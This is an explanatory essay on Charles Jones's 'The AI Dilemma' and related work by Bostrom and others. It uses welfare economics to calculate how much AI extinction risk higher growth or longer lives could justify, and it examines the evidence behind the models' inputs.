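# Charles Jones's "The A.I. Dilemma": how much extinction risk economic growth could justify

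## The question and the first model: how long to run a risky AI

Economists have long put prices on small risks of death, mostly to help governments decide how much to spend on safer roads or cleaner air. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles I. Jones, a Stanford economist who works on long-run growth, applies this method to existential risk, which in his models means the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) kills every human. He supposes that AI could make people far richer but could also kill everyone, and he asks how large a risk of extinction a society should accept for the sake of higher incomes.

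Jones thinks the benefit and the danger of AI go together. In his growth models, new ideas raise incomes, and the supply of researchers limits the supply of ideas. A computer program that could do research would remove that limit because "you can just spin up a million instances of it", as Jones says in the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) article *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*. But a machine that out-thinks every human researcher could also leave humans behind, or annihilate them, if its goals differ from theirs. A weaker AI would probably neither transform the economy nor threaten humanity. It is therefore inconsistent to weigh a transformed economy against a trivial danger, or an extinction threat against slightly better software. Jones offers this link between benefit and danger as a judgement and does not measure it, and he grants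 that both outcomes may prove unlikely.

Jones presented the models in May 2023 in an online Princeton lecture, which Markus' Academy summarised. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the working paper that November, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version, Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*, in December 2024. The numbers below come from the working paper.

### What a year of life is worth

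Jones compares higher consumption with survival by measuring both in utility, u(c), which is how good a year of life is for a person who consumes c that year. He sets the utility of being dead to zero. The choice of zero is arbitrary, but with death at zero, life is worth having only if its utility is positive.

An extra $1,000 matters more to someone living on $5,000 than to someone living on $500,000, so the graph of utility flattens as consumption rises. Curvature, γ, measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption fades. Economists also call it risk aversion, since a person for whom more money soon loses its appeal has little reason to stake what they already have on getting it. Jones uses the standard family of utility functions in which γ is constant, CRRA utility (for "constant relative risk aversion"). If consumption doubles, the benefit of the next dollar falls to a half when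 γ = 1, to a quarter when γ = 2 and to an eighth when γ = 3. The formulas are:

u(c) = ū + log c, when γ = 1 (log utility)

u(c) = ū − 1 / [(γ − 1) · c^(γ−1)], when γ is above 1

The constant ū sets how good life is compared with death. Without it, every utility in the second line would be negative and everyone would be better off dead. Log utility rises slowly but without limit as people get richer. Utility in the second line is bounded, because the term after the minus sign shrinks towards zero as people get richer, so utility approaches ū but cannot pass it.

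Jones gets ū from what people pay for safety. Suppose each of 10,000 people would give up $1,000 to escape a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying. Between them they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death, and that sum is the value of a statistical life (VSL). Jones takes roughly this figure for the United States and applies it to a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live:

$10 million ÷ 40 years = $250,000 per year of life

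$250,000 ÷ $40,000 of consumption per person = 6.25, or about 6

The average American values a year of life at about six years of consumption. Jones calls this value v(c) and defines it as u(c) / [u′(c) · c], where u′(c) is the benefit of one more dollar. Dividing utility, u(c), by u′(c) converts it to dollars, and dividing by c converts the dollars to years of consumption.

A year of life can be worth six times what a person spends in it because we measure its value in terms of the last dollar spent, which is the least useful one. The first few thousand dollars keep a person fed and housed, so they are worth far more than their face value. If utility were a straight line starting from zero, every dollar would count the same and v would equal 1.

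### When to switch the AI off

In the first model, a social planner decides only how many years, T, to run the AI. The planner is an imagined single decision-maker who maximizes expected total welfare. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at rate g and humanity faces an annual extinction risk of δ. After T years, consumption per person is c₀ · exp(gT), where c₀ is today's level, and the probability that humanity has survived is exp(−δT).

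Jones then makes a drastic simplification. All the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors consume the resulting amount for ever. (T is really a measure of how intensively society uses the AI, though "years" is the natural way to read it.) With N people and a discount rate ρ, which shrinks the weight of welfare the further off it lies, a constant utility of u(c) for ever adds up to N · u(c) / ρ. The planner maximizes that sum times the chance of survival:

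exp(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀ · exp(gT))

Now let the AI run a moment longer. Per person, the extra danger costs δ · u(c), the chance of extinction times everything a living person has. The extra growth brings g · c · u′(c), the added consumption times what a unit of it is worth. The planner carries on while the gain is larger and stops when the two are equal:

δ · u(c) = g · c · u′(c)

Divide both sides by δ · c · u′(c), and the stopping rule becomes

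v(c) = g/δ

As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them in terms of consumption, at least when γ is 1 or more. The planner runs the AI until life becomes too valuable to keep risking.

The rule does not depend on the population N or the discount rate ρ. Doubling the population doubles both the number of lives at stake and the number of people to enrich. A planner who cares more about the distant future has more to lose from extinction and, in the same proportion, more to gain from centuries of high consumption. Steady population growth doesn't affect the rule either, since it only changes the discount rate. These effects cancel because the first model is simplified. In Jones's second model, where growth takes time and AI may also lengthen lives, the discount rate matters a great deal.

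The simplification also makes AI look better than it should in one respect. Consumption stays constant once the AI stops, so a planner who never starts it gets today's living standards forever, instead of the ordinary growth of 2% a year that the United States has had for 150 years.

### The numbers

Jones sets g to 10% a year, a deliberately high value, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. He tries annual risks of 1% and 2%, which he describes as "completely made up". With today's consumption set to 1, he chooses ū for each γ so that the value of life starts at 6.

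With an annual risk of 1%, the ratio g/δ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until v(c) rises from 6 to 10. The parameter γ determines how much richer people must become before that happens.

With log utility, v(c) = 6 + log c, which reaches 10 when log c = 4, or c is about 55. At 10% growth a year, consumption takes 40 years to rise 55-fold. With a 1% annual risk of extinction, the chance of surviving those 40 years is exp(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts a 33% total risk.

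With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c = 11/7, or 1.57. Consumption needs to rise by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years. With γ = 3, the formula is v(c) = 6.5c² − 0.5, and the planner stops even sooner.

| γ | Annual risk | Consumption multiplied by | Years of use | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1% | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |
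| 1, 2 or 3 | 2% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

A 55-fold rise is about three times the 18-fold growth in US income per person since 1870, and slightly more than the roughly 50-fold gap in living standards between Americans today and people in the least developed countries. Yet the planner with γ = 2 gives up nearly all of it. For that planner, life today has a utility of 6 and the maximum is 7, so Americans already have six-sevenths of the utility that consumption could ever provide. Which row of the table is most relevant depends on whether real people's utility levels off that sharply, which is an empirical question.

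With log utility, running the AI for 20 years instead of 40 captures 78% of the possible gain in expected welfare and lowers the extinction risk from 33% to 18%. The planner still chooses 40 years, because expected welfare is slightly higher.

Jones made up the annual risks, and the log row of the table depends almost entirely on them, while the cautious rows depend on them very little. With log utility, a lower annual risk leads the planner to accept a *higher* total risk, because running the AI for much longer becomes worthwhile. At 0.5% a year, the planner runs it for 140 years and accepts a 50% chance of extinction, and as the annual risk shrinks towards zero, the total approaches 63%. With bounded utility, the total never exceeds about 5.4% for γ = 2 or about 2.9% for γ = 3, whatever the growth rate and the annual risk.

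### A threshold that does not depend on curvature

At an annual risk of 2%, the planner never switches the AI on, because g/δ is 5 and the value of life is already 6. Jones works out only this case, but a general threshold follows from his rule in one more step.

One more year of AI raises a person's utility by a proportion g/v(c). At today's consumption, v(c) is 6, so the first year of 10% growth raises utility by 10%/6, or 1.67%. That year also lowers the chance of survival by δ, so it isn't worth the risk if δ is above 1.67%. Every later year is worse, because v(c) rises with consumption and the proportional gain shrinks. So for every γ of 1 or more, the planner leaves the AI off if the annual risk exceeds g/6.

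The curvature parameter γ determines how long to run an AI that is safe enough to start. Whether to start depends instead on the growth rate, the annual risk and the value of life today, so people who disagree completely about γ could still agree on that decision.

The argument fails when γ is below 1, because v(c) then falls as people get richer. With γ = 0.5 and an annual risk of 2%, the first year of AI still lowers expected welfare, but a long enough run produces a net gain. Expected welfare grows without limit as T increases, even though the chance that anyone survives goes to zero. Jones concentrates on γ of 1 and above, as most of macroeconomics does.

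The threshold rises and falls with growth, and Jones has since given reasons to expect growth slower than 10%. Taylor (2026), in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*, reprints the abstract of Jones's essay "AI and Our Economic Future", in which Jones argues that "weak links", the tasks that still need slow humans, will delay the large economic gains and may even bring the dangers forward. In Jones (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of the essay, he suggests that growth could pass 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all of those tasks. At 5% growth the threshold is 0.83%. An annual risk of 1%, which gave the 33% result, would then be too high to start the AI at all, even with log utility.

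The 6 is also an average, and poorer people have a lower v(c). With γ = 2, someone on half of average US consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and would accept an annual risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while the limit for someone on twice the average is 0.77%. Jones concludes that people in poor countries may be more willing than Americans to gamble on AI. In the SIEPR article he also worries that the entrepreneurs who build these systems, and who are making the choice, may tolerate more risk than the average person.

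### The "1 in 3" sentence in June 2026

In June 2026 word spread that Jones would join Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force* confirms that he went on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute. Critics went back to the 2023 paper. In a social media post, *Chad Jones, economist who'll be joining Anthropic*, Miotti (2026), the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, quoted Jones's summary of the log case, that "it is optimal to take a 1 in 3 chance of ending human existence" for a 55-fold rise in living standards.

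Miotti quoted the sentence accurately, including its opening words, "with log utility". Those words state the whole condition for the claim, but few readers outside economics would know that. Within a week, Коваленко (2026) quoted the same sentence with the condition intact in *«Приемлемая» 33-процентная вероятность вымирания людей*, a Russian-language news report whose headline calls a 33% probability of human extinction "acceptable". The report then dropped the condition and restated the claim as Jones's own opinion that a 33% risk is acceptable.

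The 33% in the table requires both log utility and an annual risk of 1%. If the annual risk is 2% instead, the planner never runs the AI. The accepted risk drops to 4% if γ rises to 2 while the annual risk stays at 1%. A planner with γ = 2 would reject the gamble in the quoted sentence, because it would lower expected welfare from 6 to about 4.7.

Kovalenko also quotes a more interesting complaint from social media. The commenter wrote that a poker player can follow the odds because good bets pay off over many hands, but humanity gets only one. The planner's calculation doesn't rely on repetition. The curvature of the utility function penalises a large one-off gamble, and does so heavily when γ is 2 or 3. The complaint has more force against log utility, where the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction, much as the commenter fears.

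The dates suggest that Jones's job at Anthropic did not shape the argument. The working paper came out more than two years before he took the job, with a statement that he had nothing to disclose. According to the author's note in the translated Jones essay, Anthropic first approached him when that essay was already in proofs, and he became a paid employee on 30 June 2026.

Jones did not present the log case as advice. He writes in the working paper that he is not offering a sharp answer on whether to shut AI down, and SIEPR reported in 2024 that he cautioned that none of his results are predictive or prescriptive. He also calls it "unappealing" that a planner with log utility would accept any risk short of certain extinction if AI could deliver infinite consumption.

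## A one-time gamble: infinite consumption and longer lives

In Jones's second model, society either adopts AI or never does, and adoption carries a one-time risk, δ, of killing everyone. If humanity survives, the danger is over, and either growth rises from 2% a year to 10% or consumption becomes infinite at once, the extreme case Jones calls a singularity. AI may also improve medicine enough to halve the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

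In the second model, a society that refuses AI still grows at 2% a year. The first model held that society's living standards constant, which made AI look better by comparison. Jones also calculates a risk cutoff, δ*, instead of assuming a risk as he did in the first model. The cutoff is the highest one-time extinction risk at which adopting AI still raises expected welfare, and readers can compare it with their own estimate of the risk.

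### Working out the cutoff

The planner adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date, with weights that shrink over time at the effective discount rate, r = ρ − b + m, where ρ is time preference (the first model's discount rate), b is the birth rate and m is the death rate. Births lower r because they add people who will enjoy the future, and deaths raise it. Jones sets ρ − b to 1%, so with a death rate of 1%, r is 2%.

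With today's consumption set to 1 and γ above 1, total welfare is

U = N₀ · [ ū / r − 1 / ((γ − 1) · (r + (γ − 1)g)) ]

N₀ is today's population. The first term in the brackets is what each person's share of welfare would be if utility stayed at its maximum, ū, from now on. The second term subtracts the shortfall from that maximum and shrinks as growth gets faster.

Extinction contributes nothing to welfare, so the planner adopts AI if (1 − δ) · U(with AI) is greater than U(without AI), which makes the cutoff

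δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

When γ = 2, ū is 7, and welfare per person is:

Without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325

With 10% growth: 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7, so δ* = 4.9%

With a singularity: 7/0.02 = 350, so δ* = 7.1%

Jones repeats the calculation for other values of γ and for a halved death rate. The formula works only for γ above 1, so he uses 1.01 to approximate log utility.

| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity, death rate halved |
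|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

### Why infinite consumption adds so little

With γ = 2, even infinite consumption would raise Americans' utility only from 6 to its ceiling of 7. Ordinary growth would eventually supply most of that gain anyway. At 2% a year, consumption doubles every 35 years, which takes utility to 6.5 after one doubling and 6.75 after two. A singularity would bring the gain forward, and at a discount rate of 2%, this is worth half as much as the same gain would be without ordinary growth. The highest extinction risk worth accepting is therefore 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1%.

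Growth of 10% closes the same gap almost as quickly, which is why Jones told SIEPR that it would be "just as good as a singularity". This is nearly true when γ is 2, where welfare is 341.7 with 10% growth and 350 with a singularity, but not near log utility, where the singularity raises the cutoff from 35% to 93%.

At γ = 1.01, utility is capped at 106, and Americans today are at 6. At γ = 1 or below, infinite consumption brings infinite utility, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of it is worth more than any finite utility received for certain. The planner therefore accepts every risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing. Disliking this result is a fair reason to distrust log utility at absurd levels of wealth, but it isn't evidence of what γ is for real people.

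### Why longer lives add so much

Halving the death rate lowers r from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the value of one unit of utility a year from 1/0.02 = 50 to 1/0.015 = 66.7. If longer lives were AI's only benefit, a planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 25%, because a 75% chance of 66.7 is worth the same as a certain 50. Faster growth raises the cutoff to 29.0% for γ = 2 and 26.5% for γ = 3.

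Jones does not report a cutoff for the case where AI lengthens lives and leaves growth at 2%, but his formula gives one. With γ = 2, welfare is 7/0.015 − 1/0.035 = 438.1 and the cutoff is 26%, compared with 25% for γ = 3 and 28% for log utility. The disputed curvature of utility hardly affects the cutoff here, although it moves it from 2% to 35% when AI only makes people richer.

In slides for a later talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) explains this by saying that rich people need more years to enjoy what they already own, not a fourth flat-screen television. He adds that "each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I.", so only the total risk of death matters to them. Medical progress and extinction are therefore measured in the same units, and the lower value of extra consumption to rich people doesn't reduce the value of saving a life from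 cancer.

The large cutoffs depend on Jones's assumption that the death rate would stay at 1% forever without AI. If ordinary research, or narrower software that couldn't kill everyone, would halve the death rate just as soon, welfare without the dangerous AI would be 438.1 instead of 325, and the cutoff for γ = 2 and 10% growth would drop from 29% to 4.3%. A slower path to the same medicine would give a cutoff in between.

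### Putting more weight on the future

People who care deeply about future generations usually want to accept less extinction risk. Jones tests this by lowering ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%, so the birth rate exceeds the rate of time preference. He reports the cutoffs for a singularity.

| γ | ρ − b = 1%, death rate 1% | ρ − b = 1%, death rate 0.5% | ρ − b = −0.45%, death rate 1% | ρ − b = −0.45%, death rate 0.5% |
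|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 95.1% | 91.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 30.4% | 3.1% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 26.9% | 0.9% | 91.0% |

Without longer lives, the cutoff approaches zero as r does, as expected. Ordinary growth eventually brings people close to maximum utility, so the advantage of a singularity shrinks over the decades, while the loss from extinction is permanent. When r is close to zero, that permanent loss far outweighs the temporary gain.

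With longer lives, the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk rises above 90%, even for γ = 3. The effective discount rate is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. One unit of utility a year is worth 182 at the first rate and 2,000 at the second, so a planner would give up a certain 182 for any chance above 9% of getting 2,000.

The exact figure of 91% deserves little weight, because Jones chose −0.45% to keep the sums finite. At −0.5%, welfare with AI becomes infinite and the cutoff reaches 100%, so the planner again accepts any risk short of certain extinction. Jones objected to that conclusion when it followed from infinite consumption, and his objection seems to me equally strong when the infinity comes from adding up life over an endless future.

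### Whether the result needs a larger population

Jones holds the birth rate constant, so when fewer people die, the population grows faster permanently. Some of the benefit of longer lives in his formula therefore comes from extra people, which many readers will not count as a benefit. He answers with a second example in which births don't rise. If N people are born each year, each lives for LE years and nobody discounts the future, welfare is (1 − δ) · N · LE · u(c). Doubling LE doubles welfare, so the planner accepts a risk of up to 50%. The population still doubles, but only because people live longer.

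The baseline cutoffs in the table also apply to someone who gives no weight to people not yet born. With a birth rate of zero and time preference of 1%, the effective discount rate is still 2%. The formula then describes one living person who has a 1% chance of dying each year and cares slightly less about later years than earlier ones. That person would accept the same 29% risk as the planner.

The cutoffs above 90% depend on counting additional people. A single person would accept such risks only with a time preference of −0.45%, which means caring more about next year than about this one. With zero time preference and γ = 2, a singularity and a halved death rate justify an extinction risk of 52% for a single person, compared with 91% when additional people are counted.

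A writer on an online forum let AI raise population growth directly, from 1% a year to 2%, which raised the cutoff from 30% in Jones's version to 52%. The writer then made welfare rise less than proportionally with population, which made the planner averse to gambling with the number of people as well as with their consumption. The cutoff fell to 36% when welfare depended on the logarithm of population, and to 8% with a more sharply curved function.

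The 36% is hard to rely on because its derivation sets today's population to 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a world that keeps its present population forever counts as no better than extinction. In the 8% version, today's population is already large enough that further growth adds almost no value. Both versions treat longer lives only as a larger population, which leaves out what people gain from living longer.

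### The interests of people now alive

Enough extra years of life can justify far larger gambles. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's earlier work helped to make human extinction an academic subject, largely by stressing how many future lives it would prevent. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he instead counts only the interests of people who already exist, and asks whether launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would lengthen their lives.

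He estimates that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching it with a risk x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. Refusing surgery isn't safe either, and about 170,000 people die every day while the world waits.

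Bostrom's 97% is so much higher than Jones's 29% because he multiplies remaining life by 35 instead of 2, and because his simplest model has no discounting. Adding Jones's 1% time preference lowers the limit to 69%. At 3%, Bostrom's medium rate in later models, the limit is 44%.

A year of life may also be worth less to someone who expects to have hundreds more. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin for double their remaining lifespan if tails meant immediate death. The planner in Jones's fixed-births example is indifferent to that toss. Bostrom therefore tries applying a curvature of 0.26, taken from health economics, to years of life instead of consumption. Without discounting, this lowers the limit from 50% to 40% for a doubled remaining lifespan, but only from 97% to 93% for a 35-fold gain.

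Jones also considers the view that life is like a cup that is full at about seventy years, so further years add little. He rejects it, partly because people's dislike of extreme old age may really be a dislike of illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80 in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value the time they have, but weaker evidence that they would risk it for a chance to live for centuries.

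The limit also varies from person to person. If superintelligence added 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 10 years left could accept a risk of up to 67% without lowering their life expectancy, while someone with 60 years left could accept only 25%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch, much as Jones found that poorer people have more reason to gamble for growth.

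### Whether extinction is more than everyone dying

Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could equally represent the expected share of the population that dies. Critics in an online discussion replied that if a 97% chance of killing everyone is worth taking, then it is also worth killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would call the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should think the gamble is worse, because after the certain killing, the surviving 3% could have children and rebuild.

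He replied that the simple model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also argued that actively killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to advance, and that the lottery makes the lives of survivors and victims very unequal. Those are good reasons to reject the lottery, but they don't explain why the end of humanity should count for no more than the deaths of the people in it, which is the part of the objection that applies to the gamble.

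In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, attacks the decision to count only existing people's well-being. He points out that living people have wishes about what happens after them, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, though he offers no survey to support that guess. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. This objection holds even if his guess is wrong, because calculating the average benefit doesn't establish consent. Most people could still refuse a gamble that is good for them on average.

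Haggstrom also suspects that readers will take away from the paper a case for speed that Bostrom can disown as a mere calculation. Bostrom writes that the analysis implies no particular policy. In the online discussion he added that he doesn't believe only existing people matter, but thinks the view is worth studying as one part of a more complicated ethics. He said governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. His critics accepted that but answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

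Jones's planner counts future people but still treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. In his formula, welfare is proportional to the initial population, N₀, and with a constant birth rate the survivors of a disaster never replace the people lost. Real populations can recover from losing a tenth of their members. Jones concedes that many people do not see the two as equal, and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs.

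He doesn't estimate how much lower, but we can get a rough idea from his formula. Suppose the end of humanity is a loss beyond everyone's death, and this extra loss is as large as all the welfare in the no-AI future. With γ = 2, 10% growth and a halved death rate, the cutoff falls from 29% to 17%. If the extra loss is ten times as large, the cutoff is 3.6%.

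## What measurements say about the models' inputs

Jones took the value of a year of life from data, but he took γ from common practice in macroeconomics and chose the growth rate and the annual risk himself. Economists and AI researchers have since gathered evidence on the last three. The evidence on γ matters most, and it casts some doubt on Jones's cautious results.

### What people pay for safety as they get richer

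If γ is 2, richer people should pay far more for safety, because an extra dollar means little to them while staying alive means as much as ever. Economists can check this against the income elasticity of the VSL, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. An economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Danial Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, worked out what Jones's models predict. (The year on his title page is wrong: he was discussing a paper that Jones wrote in 2025.)

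In dollars, a year of life is worth u(c)/u′(c). When consumption rises by 1%, u(c) rises by 1/v percent and u′(c) falls by γ percent, so the ratio rises by the sum of the two:

income elasticity of the VSL = γ + 1/v

With v at 6, the second term is 0.17. A γ of 2 therefore implies an elasticity of about 2.2, so someone with 10% more income would pay about 22% more for the same cut in risk. Lashkari cites elasticity estimates of 0.5 to 1, which imply a γ of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. Even log utility implies an elasticity of 1.17, which is above those estimates.

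Jones's planner stops only if the value of life rises faster than consumption, meaning that its elasticity with respect to consumption is above 1. Otherwise, v(c) never climbs to g/δ. If the elasticity is below 1, v(c) falls as AI makes people richer, and the case for continuing gets stronger every year.

Take γ = 0.5, near the middle of Lashkari's range. Setting v to 6 today gives u(c) = 4 + 2√c, and with 10% growth expected utility after T years is

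exp(−δT) · (4 + 2 · exp(0.05T))

The growing term rises at 5% a year while the chance of survival shrinks at rate δ, so expected utility eventually grows without limit whenever δ is below 5%. At a risk of 1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting a century, yet expected utility by then is 111, compared with 6 today. After 500 years the chance of survival is below 1%, and the planner would still choose to continue. For other values of γ below 1, the threshold for the annual risk is (1 − γ) · g, which is 7% for γ = 0.3 and 2% for γ = 0.8.

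Taken at face value, then, the measurements make the planner far more reckless than the log case that alarmed Jones's critics.

### Why the estimates disagree

Most low estimates come from comparing people at about the same time. *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Aldy, 2002) reviewed more than 60 studies of what people accept or pay for changes in their risk of death, and found an income elasticity of about 0.5 to 0.6. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) used surveys that ask people directly what they would pay, and estimated an elasticity of about 0.55 for rich countries and 1.0 for poor ones.

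Estimates from long-run growth are higher. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn followed the incomes of American workers over several decades and found an elasticity of 1.5 to 1.7, which would put γ at about 1.3 to 1.5. *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* (Hammitt and Robinson, 2011) reports that comparisons between countries can also give values above 1. In principle both methods should give the same number. The results may differ because the elasticity changes with income, or because the studies cannot control for everything that varies with income, such as attitudes to risk, job markets and health care.

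Jones asks about a whole society getting richer, so the long-run estimates seem closer to his question. But medicine and attitudes also changed over those decades, so the estimates don't isolate the effect of income.

Hammitt and Robinson give a good reason to distrust the low estimates of the income elasticity when incomes differ widely. In 2007 the average American income was about $46,000, and an American would pay about $630 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Average income in Sub-Saharan Africa was $1,900. With an elasticity of 0.47, which the US Department of Homeland Security has used, someone on that income would pay about $140 for the same protection, more than 7% of a year's income. Hammitt and Robinson call such results nonsensical, and it is hard to believe that someone who struggles to afford food would pay that much.

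High values of γ have the opposite problem. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is negative for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the US average. Living standards in the least developed countries are about a fiftieth of America's, so Jones's formula implies that people there would be better off dead. For life at that level to have positive utility, γ can be no higher than about 1.2.

Studies of choices that involve only money give higher estimates of γ than the safety studies do. Ali Elminejad, Tomas Havranek and Zuzana Irsova did a meta-analysis of about 1,000 estimates from studies of consumption and saving. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish larger estimates, they put γ at about 1 in economic applications and between 2 and 7 in financial ones.

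Readers can also estimate their own γ by imagining a coin toss that would either double their income for life or cut it permanently. The largest cut they would risk is 66% if γ = 0.5, 50% if γ = 1, 33% if γ = 2 and 24% if γ = 3. I suspect few people would risk two-thirds of their income.

Here is how Jones's results change over the disputed range. The rows for 0.5, 1.2 and 1.5 are calculated from his formulas and do not appear in his paper.

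| γ | Elasticity of the VSL today | First model: total risk accepted (1% a year, 10% growth) | Second model: risk cutoff (10% growth, no longer lives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | approaches 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 1.17 | 33% | 35% |
| 1.2 | 1.37 | 14% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 1.67 | 8% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.17 | 4% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 3.17 | 2% | 1.9% |

When γ rises from 1 to 1.2, the accepted risk falls by more than half in the first model and by about two-fifths in the second. None of these studies can reliably detect such a small difference in γ.

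### From everyday risks to extinction

Looking for a single value of γ may be a mistake. Masterman and Viscusi found a lower elasticity in rich countries than in poor ones. A constant γ low enough to produce 0.55 in rich countries implies an even lower elasticity in poor ones, so no CRRA utility function fits both results. The curvature of utility probably varies with income, and the gamble on AI depends on the curvature at incomes far above today's. There is no data on choices about safety in a society 55 times as rich as the United States. People there might have little more to gain from money, as γ = 2 implies, or they might have found new things worth buying.

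The risks are also much larger than those economists have studied. A person who pays $1,000 to escape a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would not pay $10 million to escape certain death, because almost nobody has $10 million. Jones's models allow for this by using the whole utility curve instead of scaling up what people pay to avoid small risks, but the shape of that curve is an assumption except near today's consumption.

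Some of Jones's results are better supported than others. The data show roughly how people at today's incomes trade a little money against a little risk. That is nearly all we need for the first year of AI, when the planner compares the growth rate with six times the annual risk. But it is a poor guide to whether a planner should stop after a 10-fold or 50-fold gain.

### How fast AI could make the economy grow

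Jones chose 10% growth to favour AI, and his own later work suggests that such growth would take time to arrive. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy in which production needs many different tasks and the slowest ones limit total output. Jones observes that a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but economists' productivity has not risen nearly as much, because a person still has to choose the data and the hypothesis. In the joint paper, he and Tonetti calculate that if machines did all cognitive work (about a third of GDP) with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by only 18%.

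They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the automation of the past 70 years, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy start improving as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. They regard these cases as extremes and expect a mixture of the two.

The historical measurements behind the simulations are rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks industry had automated in which years, a step they call heroic. Its estimates imply that machines in US private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that figure drops to 0.1 points.

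The economists Moll and Imas (2026) reach a similar view in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*. They accept that AI capabilities are exploding but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline, but not a forecast. Even that would be a large change, since growth of 4.7% a year doubles incomes in 15 years. They argue that double-digit growth requires several things at once: AI must quickly automate most of the economy and also speed up research, people must keep spending heavily on what it automates, firms must find buyers, and cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain. They have bet that growth in US income per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They would win even if growth reached 12%, so the bet is a weak test of their baseline.

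People who build AI often expect faster growth. Moll and Imas quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on growth of 10 to 15% a year, and an Anthropic researcher who advises planning for an economy that doubles in a year. *AI and explosive growth redux*, from the research group Epoch AI, presents a model in which growth can exceed 20% once AI has automated 30% of tasks. In Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger who heard Jones speak expects at least 30% growth by 2040 because automation will come sooner than Jones allows. Both sides expect very capable machines, but they disagree about how quickly firms will use them and how much the tasks left to humans will limit growth.

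With 5% growth instead of 10%, the planner's limit on the annual risk halves to 0.83%. In the second model, the cutoff for the one-time risk falls from 4.9% to 3.2% for γ = 2 and from 35% to 17% near log utility. If AI also halves the death rate, slower growth makes little difference, lowering the cutoff for γ = 2 from 29% to 28%.

The cutoff also depends on when the fast growth starts. Jones's second model assumes it starts on the day society adopts AI. If growth instead stayed at 2% for 15 years before rising to 10%, while all the danger still came at the start, the cutoff for γ = 2 would fall from 4.9% to 2.7%. Jones worries about a similar situation in his recent essay, where the slow tasks delay the gains but not the dangers.

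### How likely extinction is

Nobody has measured the risk of extinction from AI, so the evidence consists of opinions. In the best-known survey, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

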